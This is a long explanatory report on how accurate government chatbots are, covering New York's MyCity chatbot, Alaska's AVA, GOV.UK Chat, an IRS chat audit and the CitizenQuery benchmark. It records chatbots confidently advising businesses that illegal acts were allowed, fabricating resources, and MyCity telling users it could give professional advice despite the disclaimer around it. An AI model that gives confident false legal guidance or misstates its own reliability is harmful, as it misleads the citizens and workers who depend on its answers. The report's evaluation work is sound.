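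Five social science students with a background in European affairs made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They scored each answer on seven criteria, such as accuracy and clear Icelandic, and separately flagged any source they thought was unfit.

The web version answered the question in 91.5% of evaluations, against 48.5% for the archive. But reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined, or 35%. They called the source untrustworthy in 87 of their 110 flags and irrelevant in the other 23. Their most common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet, was an opinion piece, or was a secondary report when the original was available. Since the average web answer cited almost six sources, the flags covered only about a tenth of all citations.

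Reviewers flagged sources in just 6% of archive answers, but the comparison isn't fair, because they could flag archive articles only for being out of date. Most flags came from one reviewer, and another might have disagreed. Even so, a public service would have trouble defending the use of a partisan blog to answer a question about a referendum.

Readers, and editors who check only the text, would struggle to spot bad sources. Web answers with flagged sources did not differ significantly from the others in how well they read, whether they stayed on topic or whether they addressed the question.

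The service had already told the model to avoid blogs and opinion columns and to prefer a list of trusted domains. The researchers ran the questions with and without the list, and the share of citations to listed domains was 21% with it and 12% without it. Unlisted sites are not necessarily bad, but a request in a prompt gives an institution little control over what the model cites.

Small technical changes may matter more. The version the students reviewed never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 web answers. In the test of the trusted list, the same model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The two setups ran a few days apart and collected citations in different formats. An audit of one setup may not hold for another, even with the same model and questions.

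A government could go further and block every site not on an approved list. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of this, because whoever keeps the list gains editorial power over a public debate. That objection is serious for a service about a referendum, but much weaker for one about passport renewals, where the responsible department's own page is the obvious authority.

An open search will find something on almost any question, but its sources are less trustworthy. A curated archive offers vetted material but leaves gaps and needs constant upkeep. Most official services would probably do better to start with the archive and expand it where users' questions go unanswered. Einarsson and colleagues also suggest adding the archive to the web version's preferred sources, since that version sometimes cited a weaker page when the archive already had a good article.

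### When should a chatbot decline?

In 87% of the evaluations where the archive version failed to answer the question, it replied that the archive did not contain enough information. The scoring counted these replies as failures, but a citizen is better off with such a reply than with a confident guess. When the archive version did answer, reviewers judged 87% of its answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% for the web version. The two sets of answers covered different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

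LLMs seldom decline to answer questions from memory. Majithia and colleagues asked 11 models questions based on GOV.UK pages, without search, and every model declined less than 2% of the time. That figure counts replies that corrected a mistaken assumption without answering as declining. They also point out that when a chatbot declines too often, people have to find the information themselves and the chatbot is of little use.

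The Government Digital Service prefers a partial answer with stated limits, or no answer, to a misleading one. A chatbot can also ask a clarifying question, but in Tlaxcala, 53% of users who received a menu of clarifying choices left without picking one. Cruz Degante estimated that the assistant could have served 93% of a test set of 200 queries if everyone had chosen from the menu, but only 71% after allowing for those who gave up.

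The chatbot could have answered the pensioner without a refusal or a menu, by saying that repayment is due only if total taxable income, including any income besides the pension, is over £35,000.

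## What happened when official chatbots gave wrong legal advice?

A tax group got GOV.UK Chat's misleading reply about the heating payment in a single test. In New York, reporters, housing specialists and readers found the city's MyCity chatbot giving wrong answers about wages, tips, evictions and many other topics. The city kept it online for another 22 months.

### The launch

New York City Mayor Eric Adams launched the chatbot on 16 October 2023 as a pilot for business owners, though city auditors later dated the launch to September. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and would offer "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on avoiding fines, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). Adams said people would get "the accurate and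 correct information" because the city had limited the chatbot to sources it knew to be accurate, Our Time Press reported in *Mayor Adams launches artificial intelligence to improve city services*.

On the same day, Adams published a plan of 37 actions for the city's use of AI. One was to develop a framework for judging AI tools and their risks, which means the city released the chatbot to the public before that framework existed.

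The chatbot's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". A small note added that it might sometimes produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The page also suggested checking answers against the links provided, but The Markup found that many answers included no links.

New York City officials were still praising the city's chatbot in March 2024, when Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, told a panel that it had "garnered trust". He brought up Air Canada, which was sued after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*.

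### Five wrong answers

On 29 March 2024, The Markup published its tests of New York City's chatbot jointly with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. Its reporters asked about tips, cash and housing vouchers, government subsidies that pay part of a tenant's rent. Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, then ran her own tests and found more errors, including one about locking tenants out. In April, other reporters found that the chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break*.

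| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The law at the time | Who stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | An employer can take a cut | Employers may not take any part of a worker's tips, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage | Restaurant and other service workers |
| Cash | A restaurant can go cash-free | Shops and restaurants must accept cash, with limited exceptions | Customers without bank accounts, and owners who could be fined |
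| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept them | Landlords must accept them, with narrow exceptions | Low-income tenants |
| Minimum wage | $15 an hour | $16 an hour from 1 January 2024 | Low-paid workers |
| Lockouts | A landlord can lock out a tenant | A landlord may not lock out a tenant who has lived there for 30 days | Tenants |

According to OnLabor (2024), the chatbot named one of the city's own websites as its source when it told an employer, "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips." State law's first sentence on the subject forbids any employer to "demand or accept, directly or indirectly, any part of the gratuities" (Justia, *2024 New York Laws*, 2024). An owner who checked the cited website might have found the mistake, but the citation also made the answer look more reliable than it was.

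The minimum wage error was a dollar an hour, or about $2,080 a year for someone working 40 hours a week. An employer who relied on the answer would also have broken the law with every paycheck.

The voucher answer concerned many tenants. About 123,000 households in the city use Section 8, the main federal voucher program, and more than 60,000 use CityFHEPS, a city program (Brand, *New York’s highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters*, 2026). The city has banned discrimination against these tenants since 2008, and its Commission on Human Rights consistently reports such discrimination as its most frequent complaint. The ban has two exceptions, both for landlords who live, or whose family lives, in the same home or small building as the tenant (New York City Commission on Human Rights, *Best Practices for Housing Providers to Avoid Source of Income Discrimination*, 2023).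 A good answer would have begun with "yes" and then described the exceptions.

Other reporters soon found more errors. The chatbot wrongly suggested to Offenhartz that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for not disclosing a pregnancy. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, as long as the restaurant assessed the damage and told customers about it. But it answered correctly when Quartz asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance.

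These reports give examples of mistakes but no error rate. In most of the published mistakes, a chatbot told a business it could do something illegal. This may partly reflect how people test chatbots, since someone checking whether a chatbot knows a rule will naturally ask about breaking it. Outdated information probably explains the $15 minimum wage answer, since the wage had increased only three months earlier. It doesn't explain the voucher answer well, because that rule was more than 15 years old.

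### Did anyone lose money?

Neither the reporters nor the city's auditors identified a worker, tenant or business that had suffered a loss because of a wrong answer. The closest evidence comes from Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade group for the city's restaurants and bars. He told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies in the chatbot's answers. So at least one owner had encountered wrong answers outside a newsroom's tests, but that owner had noticed the errors.

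The lack of a known victim is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. A tenant turned away by a landlord would have no reason to suspect that the landlord had consulted a city chatbot. A waiter might know that the boss was taking tips, but not why. Only the person who asked the question saw the answer, and in most of these examples that person stood to gain from it, at least until an inspector or a lawyer got involved. The city also said that it deleted the chatbot's data within 30 days, apart from reviewing questions to improve the answers, so it would have been hard to trace a loss to a conversation.

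The city's chatbot got little use compared with the federal phone bots. The city said in 2024 that it had given "thousands of people" timely and accurate answers. In July and August 2025, people asked it just over 2,200 questions, roughly 35 a day.

### The mayor's defense and the new disclaimers

Adams admitted on 2 April 2024 that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas", but refused to take it down. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. He promised to fix the problems and build "the best chatbot system on the globe". His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that had improved after a bad start.

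This argument is partly right, because users ask questions that developers never think of, and some faults will appear only in real use. But the city already knew about these faults. The chatbot was still giving the wrong answer that shops could refuse cash on 4 April, six days after The Markup reported that error. The city could have learned from the public's questions while blocking answers on the subjects it knew the chatbot got wrong. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called Adams's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

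The city added a more prominent notice to the page, describing the chatbot as "a beta product", meaning one still in testing, and telling people not to use its responses "as legal or professional advice". In a statement to Engadget, the technology office defended the change as part of its commitment to "reliability and transparency" (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024).

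When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." Evidently nobody had made sure that the chatbot's answers agreed with the notice on the page around it.

Whatever its legal effect, the disclaimer undid much of the chatbot's purpose. The city had offered owners quick advice on complying with its rules, but now told them to check every answer against the web pages they had hoped to avoid reading.

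Staff later improved some answers and appeared to limit the kinds of questions the chatbot answered, according to The Markup. By early 2026 users also had to accept its limitations before asking a question. Yet in March 2025 the city had expanded the chatbot's scope by adding information from the 311 service on government programs of all kinds.

### What the auditors found

Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller (its elected financial watchdog), published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* on 30 December 2025. The audit covered the whole MyCity project, and the auditors also tested its chatbot.

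The auditors found the chatbot's answers inconsistent. When they asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, the chatbot said it had no information and that its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics". When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. It could not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but could with "any summer camp park program for 5 year old kid". Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" affected the response. The auditors pointed out that this sensitivity to wording could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or with English as a second language.

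By this time the chatbot was also failing to answer questions it should have handled. In the technology office's own analysis, it did not answer 23 of 48 such questions. For example, it could not name the current mayor or explain how to apply for childcare. The earlier restrictions may have contributed, but the auditors did not establish the cause.

The auditors also tried questions that the chatbot had answered badly, according to press reports. They published no separate results for these, so we don't know whether the city ever fully corrected the answers on tips or vouchers.

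The technology office claimed that the chatbot's answers were over 95% accurate every week. The auditors objected that the office had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts its system recorded, not by the number of questions people asked. If people asked 100 questions, the system recorded 90 of them, and staff judged 86 answers accurate, the office's method would give 96% and the auditors' 86%. Using their own method, the auditors calculated accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out responses it had marked as having "room for improvement". All of these figures rely on the office's own judgments of which answers were accurate.

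The dispute over user feedback has a similar explanation. Of the 70 people who clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" in July and August 2025, 50 chose "thumbs down", so the auditors reported 71% negative feedback. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Fifty votes out of just over 2,200 questions is about 2.3%, so both figures may well be based on the same 50 clicks. The office's figure counts everyone who clicked nothing as satisfied, while the auditors' figure covers only the 3% or so who clicked, and annoyed people may be more likely to click. Neither figure is a good measure of how many answers were correct.

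The auditors made seven recommendations. The first was to review whether to continue, change or end the MyCity project, and the last was to "red-team" the chatbot (deliberately try to make it fail). The other five concerned project planning, a dedicated management team, holding contractors to their promises, alerts for ineligible childcare applications and website speed.

The New York City Comptroller's *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation* (2025) reports that the technology office disagreed with all seven recommendations and "chose not to implement any changes". The office did welcome a review of the project under the incoming mayor and agreed that a larger in-house technical team would help. It said it already did red-teaming, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The auditors could not tell from this whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent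 answers.

The office also told the auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. After two years, the "beta" label had become permanent, and users could no longer take it as a sign that improvements were coming.

### Withdrawal, and what it cost

The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in late January 2026 that he would scrap the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down. A message on its page said the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website.

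Mamdani presented closing the chatbot as a way to save money. The reporting also played a part, since a member of his transition team had read it and suggested the chatbot as a possible cut. But half a million dollars was about 0.004% of the city's $12 billion budget gap, and Mamdani more or less conceded that the saving was small when he called the chatbot an indication of how the city had been spending. A cheaper chatbot with the same faults might have lasted longer, since this one stayed open under Adams for nearly two years after its errors were published.

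Building the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, a figure that does not cover the MyCity project as a whole. The chatbot's maintenance cost is unclear. The city's main agreement with Microsoft was not on the public record, as the AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, told the City Council.

The whole MyCity project had cost about $60 million by September 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Contract details and spending for MyCity development* (2024), and more than $100 million by October 2025. That money went through more than 120 agreements with about 50 contractors. It paid for other services besides the chatbot, including an online childcare portal that had received more than 120,000 applications and renewals by June 2025. The chatbot's known cost was less than 1% of the total.

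Removing the chatbot left open how the city should manage future ones. In 2023, New York State's comptroller had found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI in city agencies. Three years later, his office found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### Alaska's delayed assistant

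Alaska's courts had similar trouble with accuracy but found it before the public did. They worked with LawDroid, a legal AI company, to build the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot to guide people through probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. The project was meant to take three months but took more than a year, according to Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed*.

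AVA was supposed to use only the court's own probate material, but it repeatedly went beyond that material. When asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. Souza, who worked on the project, said the team had such problems "regardless of the model", in an NBC News story reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. A grieving person could have wasted an afternoon on that answer, and a similar fabrication about a deadline or a form could have done more harm.

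The team wrote 91 test questions, asked AVA each one, and checked the answers for accuracy and clarity. LawDroid then adjusted the system to bring its answers closer to the approved content. After several rounds, the team cut the list to 15 questions for continued checks, according to Court Leader (2026). A shorter list is easier for a small staff to repeat whenever the system changes, but it will miss more errors.

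People testing AVA also said they were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss, so the team removed most of its condolences.

Stacey Marz, administrative director of the Alaska Court System, said the team had wanted its chatbot, AVA, to match what human staff at the self-help center can do, but had to "shift our goals". The courts released AVA in January 2026, and it was still on their website in May. AVA had passed its tests, but the courts' *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page includes a question about whether users should double-check its answers.

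### How the official responses compare

| System | Who found the errors | When they found them | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity chatbot, New York | Reporters, housing specialists and readers, later city auditors | From five months after launch | Added disclaimers, corrected some answers and limited questions; a new mayor withdrew it about 22 months after the first report |
| AVA, Alaska | The project's own team | Before launch | Delayed the release, lowered its goals and reworked the answers |
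| GOV.UK Chat, Britain | The tax group LITRG | As access widened in May 2026 | Kept it open, with advice to double-check answers |

Alaska's approach looks best, but its task was much easier. Probate in one state is a narrow subject, and 91 questions can cover a fair part of it. New York's chatbot had to deal with rules from many agencies, on subjects ranging from funeral prices to compost. No list of that length could have covered them all, although almost any sensible list would have included the minimum wage.

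The courts also had less to lose by waiting. Their users could still turn to the self-help center, and a late chatbot would embarrass only the people building it. Adams had announced his chatbot as a citywide first, which made it politically harder to retreat. One of the contractors described the city's attitude during development as "How do we get to yes?" and said concerns were treated as something to work through but "not as a means to slow things down".

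Delaying a chatbot for more testing may also leave people without useful help. If New York's chatbot was right roughly nine times in ten, as the recalculated figures suggest, withdrawing it took away many correct answers along with the wrong ones. But the official web pages remained, and an owner can at least read the rule there. To keep the correct answers, a city could have started with a few subjects that its lawyers had checked and sent people with other questions to those pages or to a person.

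## How accurate are government chatbots, and who checks?

Auditors of New York's chatbot recalculated its accuracy at about 90%, and the Government Digital Service reports 90% for GOV.UK Chat. Yet New York's new mayor closed the city's chatbot, while the British government opened GOV.UK Chat to everyone with its app. These percentages mean little unless we know which questions were tested and who decided what counted as correct.

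### Testing GOV.UK Chat

Developers built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and tested it in five phases. Only government staff used it in the first three, and some of them deliberately tried to break it. A dozen outside users tried it in the fourth, and the service invited 1,000 people to a private pilot in the fifth. The results were mixed. According to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the answers "did not reach the highest level of accuracy" that a site like GOV.UK demands. Some questions went unanswered because the relevant page was too long for the system to process. In a few cases the chatbot presented false information as fact, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate.

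Some users in the pilot also underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. This is a problem for any official chatbot, because the usual way to deal with the remaining errors is to warn users about them.

Two public pilots followed. On the website, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In the app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in October 2025. After the website pilot, staff read and scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, equal to about 4.5% of all questions asked. After the app pilot, they reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope. They also watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each and had 15 others keep a diary of their use for a week.

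The Government Digital Service says accuracy rose over this period from 76%, its "earliest benchmark", to 90%. It credits its data scientists and better models, having moved from OpenAI's technology to Anthropic's Claude. The starting point is a little uncertain, because Lord Vallance, a government minister, told Parliament in November 2024 that answers in the first user test, a year earlier, were accurate 80% of the time. The two figures may come from different questions or scoring rules. With either starting figure, the share of inaccurate answers has fallen by at least half.

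The chatbot also leaves fewer questions unanswered. In the website pilot, people sometimes got no answer because the system could not confidently answer a question as they had phrased it. Developers then let it ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

Speed has been harder to improve, because the more powerful models were also slower. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. Test users liked seeing an answer appear as the model writes it, but to offer this the team would have to redesign part of the safety check described earlier, which screens each reply before the user sees any of it.

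In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The service analyzed only 45 survey responses from the app pilot. If the percentages come from those, they represent 33 and 29 people, and the true shares could easily be a dozen points higher or lower. In the 2023 test, which had 157 responses, nearly 70% found the chatbot useful and just under 65% were satisfied.

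User satisfaction seems to have barely changed, although accuracy improved a great deal. Slow answers may have held satisfaction down, since people in the tests were happier when the team simulated faster ones. Users may also find it hard to tell a right answer from a wrong one, since anyone who already knew the rule would have had little reason to ask.

### What counts as an accurate answer?

The Government Digital Service judges the chatbot on six criteria. The failures in the table are invented examples.

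| Criterion | What it requires | An answer that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the GOV.UK content retrieved for it | One that adds a rule the model remembers from its training |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly | A refusal to explain child benefit, which GOV.UK covers |
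| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | One that gives last year's passport fee |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | One that lists two of the three documents an applicant needs |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | "Yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday |
| Reputational safety | The chatbot avoids inappropriate content | A joke about a minister |

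An answer can meet one of these criteria and fail another. If the model repeats an outdated page, its answer is grounded but wrong about the law. An answer drawn from the model's training data can be accurate but ungrounded, and the next one may be wrong.

Subject experts score some answers and automated tools score others. According to DSIT's October 2025 record of the system, one of these tools is an LLM acting as a judge, which measures factual precision and factual recall, among other things. Precision is broadly the share of an answer's statements that are right, and recall is the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes. If a user needs three documents and the answer correctly lists only two, it has perfect precision but a recall of two-thirds.

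The headline accuracy figure of 90% may understate how often the chatbot is at least partly useful to people. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers they marked inaccurate dealt with part of the question correctly.

But the government is assessing its own chatbot, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. Its evaluation sets, which pair typical questions with ideal answers, were not public as of DSIT's record. The government has not said which set of answers produced the 90%, and gives a single figure for all topics. If the figure came from a random sample of about 1,000 answers, chance would move it by only about two points in either direction, but the choice of questions could move it much further.

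In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Parliament on the government's behalf that "independent evaluation" was part of how it assessed the chatbot. She named two outside contributors, the AI Security Institute, which is a government body, and Anthropic, which supplies the model. Both helped to guard against malicious use. In the two pilots, people tried 508 times to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful reply, and every attempt failed. That is a good record on misuse, but it is little evidence of how accurately the chatbot answers genuine questions, such as those about pensions.

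The service also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. This may well be true, since the chatbot searches official guidance before answering. But the post making the claim doesn't name the assistants or give their scores.

Any score also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The app pilot ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and the developers built the chatbot so they could switch to newer models. A new model will probably be better on average, but it may get some questions wrong that the old one got right, so the team has to rerun the tests after each change.

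### What would 90% mean for the people asking?

If people ask GOV.UK Chat 1,000 questions within its scope and it answers 88% of them, 120 go unanswered. If 90% of the 880 answers are accurate, 792 are right and 88 are wrong or incomplete. About 79% of the questions therefore get an accurate answer.

Many people will ask more than one question. If each answer has a 90% chance of being accurate, the chance that two are both accurate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For five answers it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance that at least one is wrong.

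This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong answer doesn't make another more likely. Real errors probably cluster. A new parent may ask five questions about the same benefit, and if the guidance on it is confusing, the chatbot may get several of them wrong. In the most extreme case, one person in ten would get five wrong answers and everyone else would get none. Fewer people would then be misled, but they would be badly misled, and comparing the chatbot's answers with each other would not help them.

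The percentage also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 questions. The first makes 100 mistakes, and each costs somebody £5 for a wasted bus trip. The second makes only 20, but each costs somebody £1,000 in unclaimed benefits. The second chatbot is right 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the first, but its mistakes cost people £20,000 in total, forty times as much.

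GOV.UK Chat's known errors vary in this way too. An answer that leaves out a processing time is a nuisance, but someone who believed the answer LITRG got about capital gains tax on a gifted house could face a large and unexpected bill. Someone the chatbot wrongly encourages to apply for a benefit will find out when the office refuses the claim, whereas someone it wrongly tells they don't qualify may never apply, leaving the mistake uncorrected.

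A more useful report would count serious errors separately and break the results down by subject. Since the app's release, users have most often wanted answers about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Mistakes about tax and benefits tend to be expensive, so an average across all topics could look reassuring even if the answers were less accurate where the most money was at stake.

### The app launch and the planned website release

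GOV.UK Chat became available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, so that staff could watch how people used it. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so only a small fraction of them had tried the chatbot before the government advertised it.

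The launch post gives no accuracy figure for the period since release, reporting only "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. The service monitors live conversations and flags possible problems for staff to review, so it should be able to publish something more precise.

LITRG's test in May 2026 provides a partial outside check. The chatbot answered some questions well. For example, when a tester who had received £5,000 in bank interest asked whether they needed to file a tax return, it correctly explained that this was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income, then added that other factors could still require one. But across its tax questions, LITRG found that accuracy seemed lower than 90%. It published no percentage, and cautioned that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax.

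The plans to put the chatbot on the GOV.UK website have become vaguer. In December 2025 the Government Digital Service intended to make it widely available across GOV.UK after the app release. In March 2026 it expected to start tests later that year to find the best way to do this. In May, staff told readers who asked about the website that they planned to "explore" it in the future. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, still calls the chatbot experimental and gives no date for a website version. The next improvement it lists is helping people with little experience of AI ask their first question.

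The delay means that people without a smartphone cannot use the chatbot at all. But it has an advantage, because app users have to opt in and see a reminder that AI makes mistakes before they ask anything. On the website, the chatbot would reach many people who had come for an ordinary page and might not notice that they were now using a chatbot.

### The IRS chat audit

The IRS's debt-collection chatbot, whose gaps came up earlier, is much simpler. It follows a script and uses no generative AI, so it cannot make up a rule. It serves people who owe tax or have not filed a return, and can connect them to an employee by live chat at the end of a session.

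TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, found that the agency had not assessed the accuracy or effectiveness of its live chat or its scripted chatbot, even though a scripted chatbot should be easy to check. The IRS had expanded the program anyway, and in June 2025 made live chat permanent. Officials had credited the chatbot with reducing telephone calls, and the agency had written in a published plan that live chat was saving time for taxpayers and employees, but the auditors concluded that the IRS had no analysis to support either claim.

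In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot, from the opening menu to the end of a session, and found 29 responses, or 14%, that needed improvement. Some contained broken links. One offered a form to download but no instructions for filling it in. The auditors also typed 53 words and phrases into the search box, and the chatbot failed to recognize or responded inadequately to 44 of them. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced lines of computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

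This 14% is not directly comparable with the 10% of inaccurate answers from GOV.UK Chat, because the auditors counted unhelpful responses, and none of their examples is a false statement about tax law. They also tested each path once, regardless of how many taxpayers use it, although a broken link on the payment page would matter more than one on a page that nobody visits.

The IRS also had poor information about its live chats. One report showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows only three. Technical staff thought employees were leaving finished chats open, which distorted the software's measurements of chat length. For 2023 and 2024, the reports listed 613,056 live chats but 635,684 codes for how they ended, because employees sometimes chose several codes and sometimes none. Managers knew the totals didn't match but had not looked into it.

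When a session with the IRS chatbot ended without a transfer to an employee, the chatbot asked the user two questions, including whether the information had been helpful. It then thanked the user and said that the IRS was collecting the feedback to improve the service. When the auditors asked for the results, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed them.

The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. It says it has corrected the broken links and inadequate responses, and has asked its supplier to add a Spanish-language search box and space for written feedback. These repairs are cheap, yet the chatbot had been running for more than three years when the auditors tested it. The agency spent about $7.2 million on its chatbots and live chat in fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

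### CitizenQuery and the commercial models

TIGTA could test every path because the paths were fixed. A commercial assistant accepts any question, so nobody can test them all. Researchers instead use a benchmark, a standard set of questions with answers to compare against. The CitizenQuery benchmark, from Majithia and colleagues, is the first for questions about government. It contains 22,066 question-and-answer pairs covering the 16 subjects on the GOV.UK home page.

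An LLM wrote all the questions and the answers used to mark them. The researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had the model invent people of different ages, incomes and education who might need each page, then write a question and a correct answer for each person. To make the questions sound natural, they gave it examples of how people ask for advice online, mostly from Reddit. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-answer pairs twice. That is a small sample, and if one of the model's "correct" answers were wrong, a chatbot that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

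To score a reply, another LLM splits it into separate claims and does the same with the reference answer. A third step checks which claims the reference answer supports. Suppose the reference answer contains five facts, and a chatbot makes eight claims, of which four are supported. Its precision is 4/8, or 0.5, and its recall is 4/5, or 0.8. The final score, called F1@K, combines the two:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 + 0.8} \approx 0.62$$

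If the chatbot had made only the four supported claims, its precision would have been 1 and its score about 0.89. Replies therefore score highest when they are about as detailed as the official answer. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of answers were correct, since even a true statement lowers a chatbot's score if the reference answer does not include it.

The table shows the results for five of the 11 models.

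| Model | Mean score | Median score | Average number of claims beyond the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 5.7 |

Every model's median score is higher than its mean. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's replies scored about 0.96 or more, but its average was only 0.81, so some of the others must have been very poor. Majithia and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to trust, because users cannot tell whether a given reply is good or poor. A chatbot that was always slightly incomplete would be easier to use, since people could learn to check for what it leaves out.

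The models also wrote too much. Claude 4.5 Haiku made nearly 17 more claims per reply than the official answer, with tables and repeated or loosely related information. When the researchers gave the models three examples of short answers, six became less wordy, but five of those six also scored lower, evidently because they left out some of the facts people needed.

The scoring has some weaknesses. The model that judged the claims, Llama 3.1 8B, is small, and it was also one of the 11 under test, so it may have favored its own replies. Claude's score of 0.87 is also a little surprising, because even with perfect recall it requires the reference answer to support roughly three-quarters of a reply's claims, and Claude's replies contained many extra claims. Repetition could explain the score, or the judge may have marked too many claims as supported. However, the researchers compared a sample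 of the judge's decisions with those of human reviewers and found only minor differences.

These results do not show whether GOV.UK Chat is better than a commercial assistant. The models in the test answered from memory, while GOV.UK Chat looks up the guidance and many commercial assistants can search the web, and the scoring rules also differ. But other people can use the benchmark, which is an advantage over the government's own tests. The Open Data Institute (ODI), the British research body behind it, is releasing the code and data and plans to refresh the questions as GOV.UK changes. The Government Digital Service could run its chatbot on the same questions and publish the result.

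### Are human staff more accurate?

A chatbot that makes mistakes may still be an improvement if the alternative makes more. The government hopes GOV.UK Chat will reduce the work of its telephone lines. Some call centers receive around 100,000 calls a day, and officials estimate the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries. On the figures above, if 50,000 callers a day each put one question to GOV.UK Chat instead, it would answer about 44,000 and get 4,400 of those wrong. To judge whether that would be an improvement, we would need to know how many wrong answers the same callers get from staff.

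The IRS audit shows how little an agency may know about this. Supervisors read one live chat per employee each month, but until 2026 the results could not count in appraisals because managers regarded the service as a pilot. The auditors examined 40 employees whose records suggested they were handling several chats at once, and confirmed it for 24. Twelve of the 24 had a chat open with a taxpayer who had logged in to discuss a personal account. An employee who switches between chats can send one person's tax details to another. GOV.UK Chat could not make this mistake because it has no access to anyone's records.

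The auditors counted 54% of the live chats as unresolved, using the agency's own codes and including people who gave up before reaching an employee. The data are too unreliable to take that figure at face value. Some chats were coded as resolved even though the employee only referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS. The codes also don't measure how often the employees' answers were right.

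Staff can do things that an information chatbot cannot. An IRS employee can open a taxpayer's account and set up a payment plan. Some people in the GOV.UK Chat pilots wanted an adviser who could see their details, and the service is working on ways to transfer users to one. Staff on the telephone can also hear that a caller has misunderstood and explain again.

Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* makes the related point that a model can beat a person on a particular measure and still be part of a less reliable service. If a chatbot answers most of the easy questions and the agency then cuts the staff who handled the difficult ones, the chatbot's accuracy score will not show the loss. The British government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), says that its helplines will remain for those who need them.

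The official website is another, cheaper alternative. In tests before the app's release, people found GOV.UK Chat faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only "comparable" to using the site's search box. The volunteers in the CIVI study, who used an ordinary search engine and had no time limit, got more answers right than the best model.

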